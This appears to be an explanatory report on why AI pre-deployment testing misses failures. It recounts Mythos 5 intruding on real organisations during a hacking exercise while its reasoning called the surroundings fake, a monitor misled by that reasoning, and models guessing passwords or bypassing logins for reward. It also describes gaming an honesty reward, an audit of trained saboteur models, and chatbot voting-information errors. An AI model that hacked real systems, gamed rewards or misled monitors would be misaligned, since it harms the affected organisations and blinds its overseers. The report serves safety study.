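The table is good evidence that the earlier tests had missed a large difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It doesn't show how often either model would do harm in real use, because an automated investigator was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often deployed models face an impossible task of this kind. In every harmful run in the hacking exercise, the model's reasoning also treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. The choice of scenario also matters, since Sonnet 4.6 has one of the lower rates in the hacking exercise but the highest in the sandbox tests.

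The original runs do not give a usable rate either. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about 4 in 100,000, but most of the other runs probably never had both an unreachable target and an open connection.

Measurement error also affected the investigation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models treated real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that its own claims about what the models believed had been too strong. When the investigators edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

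The same reasoning could mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed from the record, it flagged about 50%. Adding the run to the monitored records would therefore have fixed the coverage error, but the monitor would probably still have missed the attack.

The choice of which version of the model to release may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these exercises, and was also trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much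 more usable, so the company concluded that users would probably prefer it too, and released it.

The alignment tests were too imprecise to inform the choice, so the employees' preference decided it. The employees may well have predicted users' tastes correctly, but Anthropic is now reasonably confident that dropping the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained another version from the same midpoint with more of the exercises. On a 1-to-10 scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

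### Who found the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that recent cases, including the disclosed cybersecurity incidents, "were caught by external evaluators". That statement fits the incident in AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and the case where Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox.

Outsiders prompted the search that uncovered the incidents in Irregular's exercises, but they did not find the incidents themselves. Anthropic found the first three in its own records within two days of starting to look. Irregular had not known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. The fourth incident came to light in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR. The accounts agree that the pre-release tests gave no warning.

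The records had been available for months. The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April, and the fourth from January. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A random review of 1% of the 141,006 runs would have about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

### Training environments checked with older models

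Staff caught another problem themselves, but only after training had begun. Mythos 5.1 learned partly by practising tasks on simulated computers. Some of these opened with a login screen but gave the model no password, so it could earn a reward only by guessing one or bypassing the login.

The habit spread beyond those environments. Anthropic built a test with login screens in environments that did not have this fault. All its production models tried to guess passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps in about 20% of runs. The company then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat. It withdrew those environments from future training until it could improve them.

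Anthropic had tested these environments before using them, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the shortcuts. It had also improved its checks without rechecking the older environments. The target population was everything the new model might try, and the older models covered only part of it.

One remedy is to give the weaker model more attempts. Suppose it finds a shortcut in 1% of attempts. Twenty attempts would have an 18% chance of revealing it, and 500 would have a 99% chance. Anthropic reports that more computing time, along with better tools and prompts, helps weaker models find more of the shortcuts that stronger ones use. But if a shortcut requires a skill that the older model lacks, no number of attempts will reveal it.

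A flaw can also persist after it is found if someone dismisses the finding. In a spring review of all kinds of training environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production mix for various faults. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Testing with a stronger model would not prevent reviewers from making that mistake.

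### A test of voting answers by outsiders

Outside testers can also have coverage problems. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

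Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface, as McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

The objection is plausible, because Fable 5.1's results through the API differed greatly from its results on claude.ai. But that difference was for harmful requests, which a model should refuse. Giving the correct registration deadline depends more on having current information, and a developer using the API may have to turn on web search, which a chat product already includes. If the nonprofit compared answers to the same questions on both interfaces, its reply is good evidence that the interface was not the main cause. Published results for each question on both interfaces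 would show whether it was.

The overall figure of 13.9% has a separate weighting problem. If every chatbot received the same number of questions, it is an average across chatbots, not across voters. The four chatbots not named in these comparisons would then have had an error rate of about 7%. If voters sent 70% of their questions to ChatGPT, 5% each to Claude and Copilot, and 20% to the others, they would get a wrong or outdated answer about 11% of the time.

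ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a second test. In its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 12% of responses to general questions in English were outdated or inaccurate (6% each), close to the 13.9% in the other study. The report found fault with 29% of responses in total, but 16% were only incomplete or unclear. ISD picked states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made the questions harder than the average voter's.

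In a 2024 test that used developer interfaces, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most of the expert raters judged about half of the responses inaccurate. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not ask election questions through the developer version of its Llama 2 model. Meta's dismissal goes too far, since developers build public products on such models, but the test did not measure the error rate of Meta's own chatbot.

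### Why the cases give no miss rate

A miss rate is the share of all existing failures that testing missed. Published cases provide part of the number missed and almost no information about the total. Suppose two labs each publish accounts of four missed failures, but one had caught 396 others before release and the other had caught four. Their miss rates are 1% and 50%, but their published records could look identical. Failures that nobody has noticed would raise both rates.

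Labs sometimes publish the problems they catch, such as the faulty computer-use environments and the calculator hacking that OpenAI described. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in February it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. These reports are too few and too selective to represent all the problems that labs fix before release.

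The system card for Fable 5.1 gives a rare view of how a lab selects which failures to publish. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate but noted that it did not separately describe two other observations by outside partners. Anthropic explained that it needed the partners' permission to describe them and considered both less concerning than the case it had published. It added that testing any frontier model turns up many minor incidents. Whether the public learns of an incident therefore depends on its severity, permission to describe it and the lab's judgement of what is informative.

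Public cases probably also overrepresent failures that are easy to see, such as absurd flattery in a screenshot, so the mix of causes among them may differ from the mix among all missed failures.

Planting faults and counting how many an audit finds is a better way to estimate its catch rate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. With only three trials, the true catch rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The result applies only to open sabotage, which should be easier to detect than sabotage by a model that reasons its way to the belief that its surroundings are fake.
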